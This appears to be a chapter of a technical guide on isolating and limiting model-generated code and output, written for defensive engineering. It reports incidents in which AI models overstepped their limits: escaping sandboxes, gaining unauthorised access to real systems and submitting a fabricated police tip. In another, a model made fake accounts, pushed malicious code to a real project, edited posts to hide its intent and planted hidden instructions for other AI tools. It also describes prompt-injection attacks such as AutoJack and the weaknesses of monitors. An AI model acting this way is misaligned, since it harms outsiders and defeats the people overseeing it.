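For arithmetic, the developer can write a small parser, a program that reads the model's text, accepts only numbers, brackets and the four basic operations, and reports an error for anything else. The parser calculates the result itself. An attacker who fully controlled the text could only make the server do arithmetic, because the parser has no operation that opens a file or starts a program. Some calculations can use a lot of computing resources, so the developer should limit the length of the expression and the size of the numbers, especially if the parser also accepts powers. If the parser only inspects the text and then passes it to `eval`, safety again depends on the inspection catching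 everything dangerous.

For the hotel search, the model can supply a field, a type of comparison and a value, such as "city", "equals" and "Paris", instead of an expression. The application checks that the field and the comparison are on its lists, then makes the comparison in code the developer wrote. Whatever the value is, the application only tests whether a hotel's city equals it. A parameterised query protects a database in the same way. An application with eight fields and six types of comparison has only 48 combinations, so the developer can test every one.

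The online shop can leave even less of the refund calculation to the model. The assistant only needs to identify the order and the items the customer is returning. The shop's code checks that the order belongs to that customer, looks up the prices and adds them. This also prevents an error that a parser would miss, in which the customer persuades the model that an item cost more than it did.

Data analysis is harder to simplify. A fixed set of operations, such as filtering, grouping, counting and averaging, can answer many questions about a spreadsheet, but users will eventually want a forecast or an unusual chart. The developer can keep adding operations, but each needs its own checks. An application meant for open-ended analysis will probably have to run general code, and its developer should assume that some of that code will be hostile and limit what the code can access.

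## Isolating generated code

Developers who have to run arbitrary code usually limit its access with a sandbox, but what they call a sandbox varies widely in strength, from a few checks inside Python to a separate virtual machine.

### What a sandbox must restrict

Suppose the online shop gives its staff an assistant that writes and runs Python programs to analyse sales spreadsheets. Each program needs the spreadsheet, somewhere to save its charts and some processor time. Any further access mainly helps an attacker, who may have hidden an instruction in one of the spreadsheet's cells.

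The sandbox should therefore hold a copy of the spreadsheet and none of the company's other files. Even a program that deletes everything it can reach will then leave the original intact.

Credentials such as passwords and API keys are easy to overlook because a program can receive them without requesting them. Many servers keep them in environment variables, settings that a new program normally inherits from the program that started it. If the analysis needs data from a protected service, the application can fetch the data with its own credentials and put only the result in the sandbox.

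The sandbox also needs limits on processor time, memory, disk space and the number of processes. An endless loop occupies a processor until something stops it, and a program that keeps requesting memory can crash other programs on the same machine. Models sometimes write such programs by accident, so these limits are useful even if nobody attacks the application.

A sandbox reused for several users can pass one user's private files or altered programs to the next. Liu, Deng and colleagues demonstrated this by rewriting local copies of applications to give later users false answers. The shop can avoid this by creating a new sandbox for each session and destroying it afterwards. Developers have a reason to reuse sandboxes that start slowly, so start-up time affects security.

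Network access needs its own rules, since a program can use it to harm people outside the company without ever leaving the sandbox.

### Five kinds of isolation

A program opens a file or sends data by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. The main kinds of sandbox differ in which software handles these requests and in what the generated code shares with the host, the machine running the sandbox.

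| Method | Shared with the host | What a failure exposes | Start-up time | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions inside Python | The application's process, memory and permissions | Everything the application can reach | Almost none | Many ordinary Python features stop working |
| Container | The kernel | The host and its other containers | Usually a fraction of a second | Almost all Linux software works |
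| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A small part of the kernel, behind a second one | The host, if the attacker also gets past the limits on the second kernel | Similar to a container | Most Linux software works, but some system calls are missing |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The hardware and the program that manages the virtual machine | The host and its other virtual machines | About an eighth of a second for a minimal system | Almost all Linux software works, but the host must support virtualisation |
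| WebAssembly | Usually the process that runs the WebAssembly code | That process's memory and permissions | Under a millisecond for small programs | Developers must compile software for it |

Restrictions inside the language are the weakest way to isolate hostile code, because the code runs in the application's own process. Semantic Kernel's blocklist was one such restriction, and the check that replaced it is too strict for a data analysis tool.

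A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, network and other processes. Containers don't need to start a second operating system, but all containers on a machine share its kernel, and a flaw there may let code escape the container. Developers can reduce the risk by blocking system calls that the code does not need. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks about 44 of more than 300 by default, according to its documentation. It blocks so few because it has to run almost any Linux program, so a developer who runs only data analysis can block more.

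gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program without the host kernel's powers, and it handles most system calls itself. An attacker who finds a flaw in it still has to get past the tight limits on which host system calls it can make.

This extra layer slows down some work far more than others. *The True Cost of Containing*, a 2019 paper by Ethan Young and colleagues, found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, and opening a file could take 216 times as long. If opening a file normally takes 5 microseconds, opening 10,000 files takes 0.05 seconds without gVisor and about 11 seconds with it. A program that opens one spreadsheet and then calculates for ten seconds would hardly be affected. gVisor's developers have since changed how it opens files, so the 216-fold figure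 probably overstates the slowdown today.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. Traditional virtual machines can take many seconds to start because they imitate a whole computer, including devices that a short Python program never uses. Amazon built Firecracker to leave out most of these devices. *Firecracker*, a 2020 paper by Alexandru Agache and colleagues, reports that the software starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory per virtual machine, beyond what the program itself uses. The main obstacle is that Firecracker needs hardware support for virtualisation, which some rented cloud servers don't provide.

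WebAssembly is a format for programs that browsers and some servers can run. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and cannot make system calls. It can use only the functions that the application gives it, so it cannot open files unless one of those functions does so. A flaw in the software that runs WebAssembly could still expose the surrounding process, so some companies put that process in a second sandbox.

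In 2019 the cloud company Fastly reported that its WebAssembly software could start a program in under 50 microseconds. Generated Python takes longer because the sandbox has to load a Python interpreter first. WebAssembly programs also tend to run more slowly than native code. *Not So Fast*, a 2019 paper by Abhinav Jangda and colleagues, found that standard benchmarks took on average 45% longer in Firefox and 55% longer in Chrome. For data analysis, the larger difficulty is often that many Python packages contain C code, which somebody has to compile for WebAssembly.

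WebAssembly can also let the company run generated code off its server. With Pyodide, a version of Python for the browser, the shop could run each analysis on the employee's own computer. The page would still have to keep the code away from the employee's login and the application's data.

### Models that attacked their own sandboxes

OpenAI tested strong isolation in 2026 by instructing its most capable models to break out of its training and evaluation environments. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Some models escaped through bugs in small virtual machines. Others found ways to communicate between machines that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

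OpenAI contributed security patches to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Docker's Moby project and Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. These projects underlie three of the five kinds of sandbox, so a developer can't treat any of them as permanently secure, though the patches don't show that they are equally weak. The models were instructed to break out and had far more computing power than most attackers could afford. The patches fixed flaws that someone else could otherwise have exploited.

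A small virtual machine or gVisor is a reasonable choice for the shop's spreadsheet assistant, with a new sandbox for each session and security updates applied promptly. If the sandbox contains one spreadsheet and no credentials, an attacker has to break out of it to reach anything more valuable. A container may be enough for a tool that runs only code its developers have reviewed, but it is riskier when strangers can influence the code and many customers share the machine.

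### CVE-2026-25592

Every sandbox has some deliberate openings, because a program that could exchange nothing with the outside would be useless. A program that charts data from a spreadsheet, for example, has to receive the spreadsheet and return the chart. Code on the host usually handles these transfers with the host's permissions, so a mistake in that code can undo the isolation even if the sandbox itself has no flaws.

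Semantic Kernel had such a flaw in a plugin that ran model-written Python in isolated cloud sessions. Each session had its own files and could not access the machine that ran the agent. But the plugin's functions for copying files to and from the session ran on the agent's machine. According to Microsoft, the developers accidentally made the download function a tool that the model could call in the .NET version. The model could then choose where on the agent's machine to save a file, and the function did not check the location.

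An attacker who could influence the model could therefore write a file of their choice onto the agent's machine. Microsoft's researchers showed that this was enough to take control of the machine. The cloud session had worked as designed, and a stronger virtual machine would not have prevented the attack.

The upload function had a similar weakness in both the Python and .NET versions. It accepted the path of any file on the agent's machine, so a prompt injection could copy private files, such as login keys, into the session, where generated code could read them. A sandbox therefore has to keep the host's secrets out as well as contain harmful code.

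Microsoft fixed the download flaw by removing the marker that let the model call the function. Microsoft says this change alone breaks the attack. Developers can still call the function from their own code.

The fix also added a check for developers who use the download function directly. It resolves each path to its full location, then compares that location with a list of permitted folders. The path must be resolved first because it can begin in a permitted folder and then lead out of it. Developers have to opt in to the corresponding protection for uploads. The flaw affects .NET versions before 1.71.0.

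The shop can avoid most of this problem by never letting the model choose a location on the host. The shop's code can create a folder for each session, copy in the employee's spreadsheet, collect only files below a certain size from one output folder, and name those files itself. The model can still determine what the chart looks like.

Files collected from the sandbox remain untrusted. A web page that the generated program writes needs the same care as a model's reply, and a spreadsheet may contain formulas that another application evaluates.

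### AutoJack

Other programs on the same machine can also provide a way around the isolation. Developers often run tools that accept connections only from localhost, the address a computer uses for itself. These tools may not require a login because their developers assume that anything connecting from the same computer is acting for its owner. That assumption is no longer safe if an agent on the computer opens web pages that strangers control.

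In June 2026 Microsoft published an attack of this kind, which it named AutoJack, on AutoGen Studio, an open-source interface for building and testing agents. A development version contained a local service for starting MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to models. Three weaknesses combined to let a web page start any program on the developer's computer:

- The service trusted connections that appeared to come from localhost. According to Microsoft, a browser operated by an agent on the same computer could pass this test.
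- AutoGen Studio's login check skipped the service because the developers expected the service to do its own check, but they had not written one.
- The service took the name of the program to start from the connection request, without comparing it with a list of permitted programs.

In Microsoft's demonstration, a user asked an agent to summarise a web page. The agent opened the page in its browser, and a script on the page connected to the local service, which started the calculator under the developer's account. The model did not have to produce harmful text or disobey its instructions. Microsoft notes that its prompt injection filter might stop an agent from being steered to a hostile page, but cannot block the script once the page is open.

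The maintainers changed the service to take the program's details from a record on the server, which a separate request has to create first, and to refuse connections that don't match a record. The service also now goes through the normal login check, but this helps only developers who have turned logins on, since AutoGen Studio can run without them.

No packaged release of AutoGen Studio included the affected service. Only developers who built the program from its public source code after the feature was added and before it was fixed could have been exposed. AutoJack is therefore better evidence of a design mistake that other tools might share than of harm to AutoGen Studio's users.

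Microsoft advises developers to run a browsing agent under a different user account, in a container or in a virtual machine. A separate account keeps the agent away from the developer's files, but both accounts normally share localhost, so the agent can still connect to local services. A container usually has its own localhost, unless the developer has connected it to the host's network. Microsoft therefore also recommends requiring a login for sensitive local services and limiting which programs they can start.

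### Egress

Even if a program cannot escape its virtual machine to reach the host, it can still send spam, attack another company's website or upload the spreadsheet it is supposed to analyse.

The safest rule is to allow no egress (outgoing traffic), and much data analysis can work without it. Before the program starts, the shop can install the usual Python packages in the sandbox and copy in the data. If a program needs live exchange rates, the shop's own code can fetch them first.

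Some tasks need a network connection. A coding assistant, for example, may have to download a package that nobody anticipated. The developer can send all the sandbox's traffic through a proxy, a server that relays requests, and let the proxy contact only addresses on an allowlist. The proxy has to run outside the sandbox so that generated code can't change its rules. The network should block every other route, including those to the company's internal services and to the DNS servers that translate names into addresses.

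An allowlist limits where traffic goes but not what it contains. If a site on the list lets people upload files, a program can use it to send data out as well as to download packages. Both Copilot leaks exploited a related weakness by using a permitted Microsoft service that forwarded requests elsewhere. The shop could instead keep its own copies of approved packages on a server that allows downloads but not uploads. This takes continual maintenance, and staff will sometimes need a package that is missing.

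The developer can also separate private data from internet access. A program that analyses customer records can run in a sandbox without a connection, while a program that searches the web runs in another sandbox with no customer records. Each sandbox then lacks one of the conditions in Willison's "lethal trifecta". This separation protects the shop's data, but the connected program can still misuse other people's websites.

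### Why Anthropic and OpenAI cut live internet access

Both companies restricted internet access in 2026 after their own models affected outside systems. The models were not following an attacker's instructions, and the companies' responses show how much they had relied on settings that turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. One outside partner had built all four tests.

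Anthropic had trouble working out how often this had happened. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a group of tests that also had internet access, and so missed one of the four incidents. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, from which an automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. Blocking internet access in advance would have been far easier than searching for incidents afterwards.

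In August Anthropic introduced a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked recent internal tests that had used its own sandbox software. It found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox boundary to reach outside systems. It found that models had used configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

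Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes more cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required an access token or fee, and worked around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the four security incidents.

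Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The cases help to explain why it chose such a broad measure, since a rule in a tool restricts only the requests that the tool can detect, whereas a test without a connection can't submit a form to a real website. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has also stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

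OpenAI had first tried to strengthen its isolation. After models in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-generated code. SecurityWeek reported that it also rearranged its network so that an attacker could not reach the internet or internal systems by compromising a single task.

On September 20 a model reached the web anyway, through a misconfigured DNS server. OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks. Its most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. Kitson reports that OpenAI considers this necessary given the current state of security and alignment research, and plans to keep the restriction until it has stronger protections. The isolation is not complete, because some of the company's monitoring and testing still needs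 outside connections.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. During research, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt the model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A program sending 100 requests a second could send 3,500 in that time, so the halt is useful as a backup to blocking the network but can't replace it.

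OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to bypass its security, but a company can't count attempts that its monitoring misses. OpenAI also accepts that more capable models may find weaknesses nobody knows about yet.

These changes concern the companies' own training and testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes models in development, which may not have completed their safety training, from released ones. A stored copy of the web would not suit a released assistant that has to check today's train times or book a ticket. The shop's spreadsheet assistant does not need live web access, so the shop can run the code the assistant generates without an internet connection and lose very little.

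## Publishing or sending model output without review

Many companies want an assistant that can send emails and post on social media, which it can't do from a sandbox without a network connection. Suppose the online shop lets its assistant answer complaints on the shop's public account, email customers about late parcels and fill in couriers' claim forms. People read this text as the shop's own words and may believe it, take offence or act on it.

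### From a reply to a post

A customer complains about a shop in a public post. The shop's code puts the post into the model's prompt, and the model writes a reply. The code then sends the reply to the social network, using a key that lets it post from the shop's account, and anyone reading the conversation can see it. Code can also send model output to a mailbox by email, or to another organisation's records through a web form, in much the same way. The shop can stop the text at any point before its code sends it. After that, removing it depends on the network, the recipient and anyone who has made a copy.

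The quickest check is a filter, a program (often a second model) that scans the finished reply and blocks it if it contains abuse, private data or a forbidden subject. It is fast enough for live conversation. However, a filter without access to the returns policy will let through false statements about it, because they look much like true ones.

The shop could also delay each post by half an hour, which is harmless for a newsletter but awkward for a customer waiting for an answer. The delay helps only if a person or another program checks the posts in the meantime.

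Checking a random sample of replies costs less than reading them all, but it limits how long a fault lasts and does little to prevent it. Suppose the assistant posts 1,000 replies a day and an employee checks a random 2% of them. If a faulty update makes 100 of the day's replies abusive, the chance that at least one falls in the sample is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. But the first abusive reply the employee sees is, on average, the fiftieth, and unless posting is delayed, the other 49 are already public.

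With human approval, an employee reads every reply before it goes out. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 replies take more than eight hours, so the shop needs one full-time reviewer. An employee who knows the returns policy can catch a polite but false reply that a filter would miss. Reviewers also make mistakes, especially when nearly every reply they see is acceptable.

As a last resort, the shop can try to withdraw the output. It can delete a post, but not the screenshots of it, and it usually can't recall an email from another company's server. The organisation that receives a form decides what happens to it.

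### Replies that only the customer saw

In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, got the chatbot on a California Chevrolet dealer's website to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The car normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. The chatbot also called the offer legally binding. The dealer did not honour it and took the chatbot down. The chatbot could not draw up a contract or change a price, so an employee would have had to act on its reply for the sale to happen, and no employee did.

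Bakke did not sue the dealer, and a claim would probably have failed. Courts generally don't enforce an offer that the buyer knows the seller doesn't mean, and Bakke had steered the chatbot into making this one. The result could have been different at a shop whose assistant can apply discounts at checkout, because the payment system might complete the order before any employee saw it.

A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery company DPD, tried to find a missing parcel, but the company's chatbot couldn't help. Beauchamp then experimented with the chatbot, which swore and wrote that DPD was the worst delivery firm in the world. Beauchamp posted screenshots on the social network X, where they drew hundreds of thousands of views. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

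DPD's software showed the text only to Beauchamp, who had asked for it and then published it. The company could not have delayed or withdrawn Beauchamp's post, and having a person approve every reply would have defeated the purpose of a chatbot. A filter on the replies might have caught the swearing. The only reported damage was DPD's embarrassment, because readers found it funny that a company's own assistant would insult it.

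### A reply that the customer believed

Air Canada's chatbot harmed a customer through an ordinary mistake about the airline's fare policy. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow this.

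In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This means giving someone false information without reasonable care, so that they rely on it and lose money. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of about C$812 with interest and fees.

Air Canada made two arguments that other companies might try. It first argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal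 saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

The same reasoning would make it risky for the shop's assistant to promise sixty days for returns when the limit is thirty. Such a reply may be only a content issue under Microsoft's rules, but a customer who relied on it could have a claim for money. Bakke would have a much harder time arguing reliance on the dealer's offer, having known where it came from.

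*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and the sum was small. The customer's conversation with the chatbot took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and the tribunal did not establish what kind of software produced the answer. The type of software matters little to the legal reasoning, which depends on where the statement appeared and whether the customer reasonably relied on it.

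In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. The journalist soon found that this was false and did not publish it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the reply as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors. Walters had also not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the reply had caused any damage.

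In the other case, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote on its public X account that taxpayers fund Campact, a German campaign group. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction that prohibited xAI from repeating the claim. The court treated the statement as xAI's own because it had appeared on Grok's account. The injunction is not a final judgment, and German and American defamation law differ, so the two cases don't establish a common rule. Still, a company has a much weaker excuse for a false statement its own account made to the public than for one that a single sceptical user read in a private chat.

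### Grok's posts of July 2025

X users can mention Grok's account in a post, and the model's answer appears as a public reply. One person's prompt therefore produces text that everyone in the conversation can read, including people who never wanted to use a chatbot.

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to eWeek, it also insulted Turkey's President Erdoğan and his late mother. Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation, and a court ordered restrictions on access to Grok's content.

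xAI traced the posts to its own software. In the explanation that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had unexpectedly added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI said the old instructions had changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Among other things, they told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so a hateful post could draw a hateful reply. The update was live for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

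Musk put more emphasis on the users' role, writing on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The two explanations are compatible, since instructions to match a user's tone would make a model easier to provoke. Czopek (2025) reports a third possible cause in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI blames other instructions, added later, and outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. Some users were clearly trying to provoke Grok, but nobody has shown that the posts needed a jailbreak.

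xAI paused Grok's replies on the evening of July 8 and deleted posts. It said that it had also acted to block hate speech before Grok posts. Later it removed the outdated code, reorganised the system around it and published the new system prompt. Most of these changes make a bad reply less likely, and only the block on hate speech works between the model and the public account.

The 16 hours are hard to excuse because xAI had an earlier warning. In May 2025, after Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the company promised a round-the-clock monitoring team to catch problems its automated systems missed. If such a team was working in July, it did not stop the posts quickly. A company can also test a new prompt on a private account, or in a small share of conversations, before using it for all public replies.

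After xAI deleted the posts from one account, their text reached another of its products through search results. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI described a related fault in Grok 4, the model it released that week. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet, found the viral jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. xAI had to change the prompt again.

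### Image edits in public replies

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could also ask Grok to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to show the person undressed or in a sexual pose, and the targets included children. When someone made the request in a public reply, Grok's account posted the altered picture in the same conversation, often under the victim's photograph.

Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse in this way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this figure from a sample of Grok's images over 11 days. The figure is therefore imprecise, but even a much lower number would be serious.

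Users needed only simple requests, and Vergnolle argues that xAI had removed safeguards or never built them. If so, many of these users did not have to jailbreak Grok, because it did not refuse. Such a picture humiliates the person in it even if viewers know it is fake, so the harm did not depend on anyone trusting the output.

X at first held users responsible. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), its safety account warned at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Punishing users afterwards did not change what Grok could generate. On January 7, Jaruszewski reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026) that Grok was still making sexualised images of prominent women and of minors.

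On January 9, X restricted image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. This meant fewer people could make such images, and X had payment details for those who did, but subscribers could still make them of anyone. In mid-January, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers.

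xAI reportedly had too few staff for human approval to replace these limits. Vergnolle cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, and an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. If only one user in a thousand asked for a single doubtful image each month, checking those 83,500 images for 30 seconds each would take about 696 hours. Three full-time employees together work about 480 hours a month. A company with so few reviewers has to either stop the software from producing such images or keep them off the public account.

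### The law on altered images

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act in January 2026. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. It said in early 2026 that the Act, as it then stood, covered illegal images that people shared on X but did not let it investigate the creation of such images in the separate Grok app. Posting Grok's output as a public reply on X therefore brought that output within reach of a law written mainly for social networks.

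Ofcom (2026) published an update on the Grok investigation on October 14, with its findings on how X handles reports of hate and terrorist content. A month earlier, in a notice about all platforms, Ofcom (2026) had warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk, although it was part of the platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X might argue that Grok is a separate service from another company. Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between the two and concludes that each of Grok's three variants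 is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. The Commission had not decided this question when Vergnolle wrote on December 3, 2026.

In the same week, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make sexualised images of real people without their consent, took effect under the AI Act. The ban targets the tools that make the images, while the Digital Services Act covers the platforms that spread them. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule before it had properly enforced the existing ones. But a rule about platforms does little for someone whose altered picture circulates in a private group, so there is a case for having both.

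The United States relies more on removing content after it is published. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. Victims can use this right without going to court, but they have to find the image first, and other users can still copy it during those 48 hours.

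### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed an incident in which nobody had tried to misuse the model. During an automated test on July 18, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, contained a form for tips.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which began "I may have information regarding this case." Claude claimed to recall someone near the street named on the page who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Claude invented the tip, and nothing in its wording would have alerted a filter that looks for abuse or dangerous information.

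According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in or opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Like a blocklist, these instructions covered only the actions they listed, so they barred sending a false tip only if Claude recognised it as destructive. The test software could have prevented a false tip from being sent without relying on Claude's judgment, by cancelling every submission or running the tasks on stored copies of the pages.

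According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. They learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them on October 7, 81 days after the submission, and they called the delay unacceptable. The only check that worked was on the receiving side, outside Anthropic's control. If the site had forwarded the tip, detectives might have spent time looking for a person who didn't exist, or questioned someone who happened to live on that street.

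Anthropic reported another case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. The false tip fits this description less well, because Claude invented the task itself and finished it.

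### Malicious code sent to a real project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a more serious incident in the same month, also without a jailbreak. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In ten runs, a model took action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

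In the worst run, after failing to solve the exercise in the intended way, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the simulated network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then looked for a project from which it believed the machine downloaded software (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The project it chose belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 got past GitHub's sign-up checks using the anonymity network Tor and a proxy service, and proposed a change containing malicious code to the project.

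On GitHub, an outsider can propose a change, called a pull request, but it enters the project only if a maintainer accepts it. Mythos 5 created several false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting its change. When someone publicly challenged its earlier posts, it edited them to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

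The model's other messages went out without such a check. It sent files and messages directly to real people, and it planted hidden instructions where other AI coding tools might read and follow them. One agent also posted public notes on GitHub offering to work with others on the exercise. Later agents found the notes and reused the accounts it had left behind. Published model output became input for another model, as it did with Grok's surname.

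AISI found no evidence of harm, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through "human vigilance" rather than a technical barrier. Its general network monitoring flagged the Tor traffic on July 28, three days after the first of these actions, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. No system monitored the models' actions in real time.

AISI's conditions were unusual. It had deliberately given the models internet access, a practice it has since changed, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, but models behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had asked the models to deceive, but AISI had not prohibited it because it did not think that was necessary for models with safety training.

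Mythos 5 might be excused if it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. AISI (2026) announced a study of this question in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools, so that no message reached a real person. They stopped the model just before it proposed the malicious code and edited its summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

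The researchers also questioned the model directly at the same point. With about four or more of the edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but still attacked when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in this experiment often behaved this way. Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model, never attacked, though Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it was being tested.

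Given these results, a company might check a message before sending it by asking a model, separately from its task, whether the message would harm anyone outside the company. A model that answers a direct question can judge better than one in the middle of a difficult task. But this check would probably have failed in the original run, where Mythos 5 had less evidence that the maintainer was real and wrongly described the people it was attacking as personas. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for Claude, which any human programmer who uses Claude might have.

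A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can miss this kind of mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of how Mythos 5 behaved in a separate incident during Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic's monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged that behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning would have seemed to justify it. In AISI's exercise, a network rule that let the models download tools but not create accounts or post messages would have applied regardless of whom Mythos 5 believed it was writing to.

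## System designs that limit what model output can do

OWASP now recommends building whole applications around limits that don't depend on the model's judgment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's 2026 guidance advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

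Several designs follow this advice. Most were meant to counter indirect prompt injection, and some assume that the user is honest, which is false when a customer jailbreaks the online shop's assistant.

### Fixed output forms

The simplest design replaces free text with a form. Suppose the shop's assistant handles returns by filling in three fields: an action ("refund", "exchange" or "ask an employee"), an order number and an amount. Ordinary code reads the form and rejects anything that doesn't fit. Many model services can also enforce the form while the model is writing, by ruling out every next token that would break it (constrained decoding). Either way, the payment system never receives a script or a paragraph of abuse in place of a number.

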